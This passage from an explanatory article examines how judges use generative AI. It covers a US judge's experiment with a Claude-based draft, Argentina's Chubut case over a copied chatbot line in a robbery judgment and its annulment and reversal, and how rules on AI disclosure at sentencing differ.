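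The council is working on its own AI system, which would use a secure national database of case files, current legislation and rulings from Morocco's highest court. This system could reduce invented precedents and protect private information. It would also give its designers more influence, because judges across the country would consult the same source.

### One American judge's test

In *Judging AI* (2025), a federal judge describes trying generative AI in a Texas voting-rights case with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. The account isn't official guidance. The judge was willing to use AI to find documents and summarise testimony, but not to draft any order that the court would file.

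As an experiment, the judge asked a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft findings on one legal claim after the court had published its own. Only two or three of the draft's 12 pages were relevant. It discussed other parts of the election law and people no longer in the case, and its analysis was often superficial. Newer models may well do better, so the result is weak evidence of what is possible now.

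Even better models might reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. The draft applied the same strict legal test as the judge had, but the judge suspected it did so only because the side arguing for that test had filed more briefs. If so, checking the draft's conclusion would not have revealed the flaw in its reasoning. A similar tool could favour prison for the burglar because the prosecution had written more.

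The judge also warns that an AI draft may anchor its reader, and suggests writing a draft first and then using AI to question it. At sentencing, a judge would choose a provisional sentence before seeing the AI's advice.

### The copied line in Chubut

A case in Argentina has tested what happens when a judge breaks the rules. In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, Chubut province, convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The written judgment included a line, evidently from a chatbot to the judge, that introduced section IV as "re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". That section rejected the defence's objections to the two most important pieces of evidence: security camera footage and an expert's comparison of it with the defendant and his car.

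The appeal judges noticed the line, although the defence had not complained about AI. In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), they annulled the judgment and ordered a new trial. They assessed the judge's conduct against the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), in place since April. The directives let judges use generative AI to help them draft documents and summarise information, but require human checking, protect confidential data and forbid judges to delegate decisions.

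The appeal judges thought the leftover line showed that any checking had been inadequate. Section IV named people involved in the trial, which suggested that the judge had given their names to the chatbot. The section also referred to an assessment of the evidence "in the following pages" that had supported the verdict, as if the judge had decided what the footage proved before deciding whether the court could use it.

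The appeal judges were mainly concerned that nobody could trace the judge's reasoning. The judgment didn't mention AI, so neither they nor the parties knew which chatbot the judge had used or what instructions it had received. The appeal judges held that the principles of transparency and supervision required judges to disclose such help. Without that disclosure, they saw a real likelihood that the judge had delegated the decision. They also admitted that they would never have discovered the use of AI if the judge had deleted one line.

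They found no earlier case in which a judge had used a chatbot to develop the reasons for a decision. The closest example they cited was Julien Neals, an American federal judge who had to replace a ruling because it relied on precedents that didn't exist. That kind of mistake is easier to deal with because anyone can look up a precedent, whereas there is no similar way to check whether a judge really thought about an objection.

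### Why the annulment was reversed

In March 2026, five months after the annulment, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a court can annul a judgment only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused the parties concrete harm. The directives on AI bind judges, but breaking them doesn't by itself make a judgment invalid.

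The court also rejected the idea that judges must reveal how they reached a decision. An appeal court reviews the reasons in the judgment, and the deliberation behind them is secret. On this view, consulting a chatbot is like consulting books and precedents, and making judges account for everything they considered or rejected would threaten their independence. The decision must still be the judge's own, and human control must be real, critical and exercised before the ruling.

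The conviction could still be overturned, because the higher court sent the case back to a new panel of appeal judges to decide the defence's original objections. The best argument for the higher court's approach is that the defence can still attack the reasons for admitting the footage if they are bad, whoever wrote them. A sound judgment should not be overturned because of an embarrassing line, and a new trial is also hard on victims and witnesses.

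The higher court requires human control to be real, but its approach makes it very hard for a defendant to show that a judge has delegated a decision. The defendant needs to know what the judge asked the chatbot and what it answered, and the judge doesn't have to reveal either.

### Why secrecy matters more at sentencing

In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli compares the annulment with T-323, a 2024 ruling in which Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a judge's use of generative AI under certain conditions. Both courts relied on the right to be tried by the judge the law appoints. That right rules out a chatbot as the real decision-maker, but it doesn't settle how much help the judge may accept or must disclose.

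The rules that are clearest on these points differ as follows.

| | AI may help with | AI may not | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, for COMPAS | Finding alternatives to prison, assessing whether supervision is safe, setting its conditions | Determine imprisonment or the severity of a sentence | They see the score and warnings, and the judge must give independent reasons |
| England and Wales | Summaries and administrative work, among other tasks | Determine the outcome or displace the judge's reasoning | Judges have no general duty to disclose preparatory work |
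| Chubut, after the 2026 ruling | Drafting and summarising | Make the decision | Judges must give reasons but need not reveal the tools they used |

Where judges can keep their use of AI private, defendants have to rely mostly on the written reasons for protection. Those reasons can protect them more easily when the law sets a standard for checking them. For example, an appeal court can decide whether the Esquel judge was legally right to admit the footage, even if a chatbot wrote the whole explanation.

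In the burglary case, the law permits either prison or probation. If a chatbot proposed prison and the judge wrote reasons to fit that proposal, an appeal court might find nothing wrong with them. The court could not tell that the judge had never seriously considered probation, and the burglar would not know to raise the issue.

Courts could reduce this risk by showing both sides any AI output that contains a proposed sentence or an argument for one, as Wisconsin does with the COMPAS score. The burglar's lawyer could then point out, before the judge decided, that the draft had left out the child. Judges would not have to list every book and spelling checker they use.
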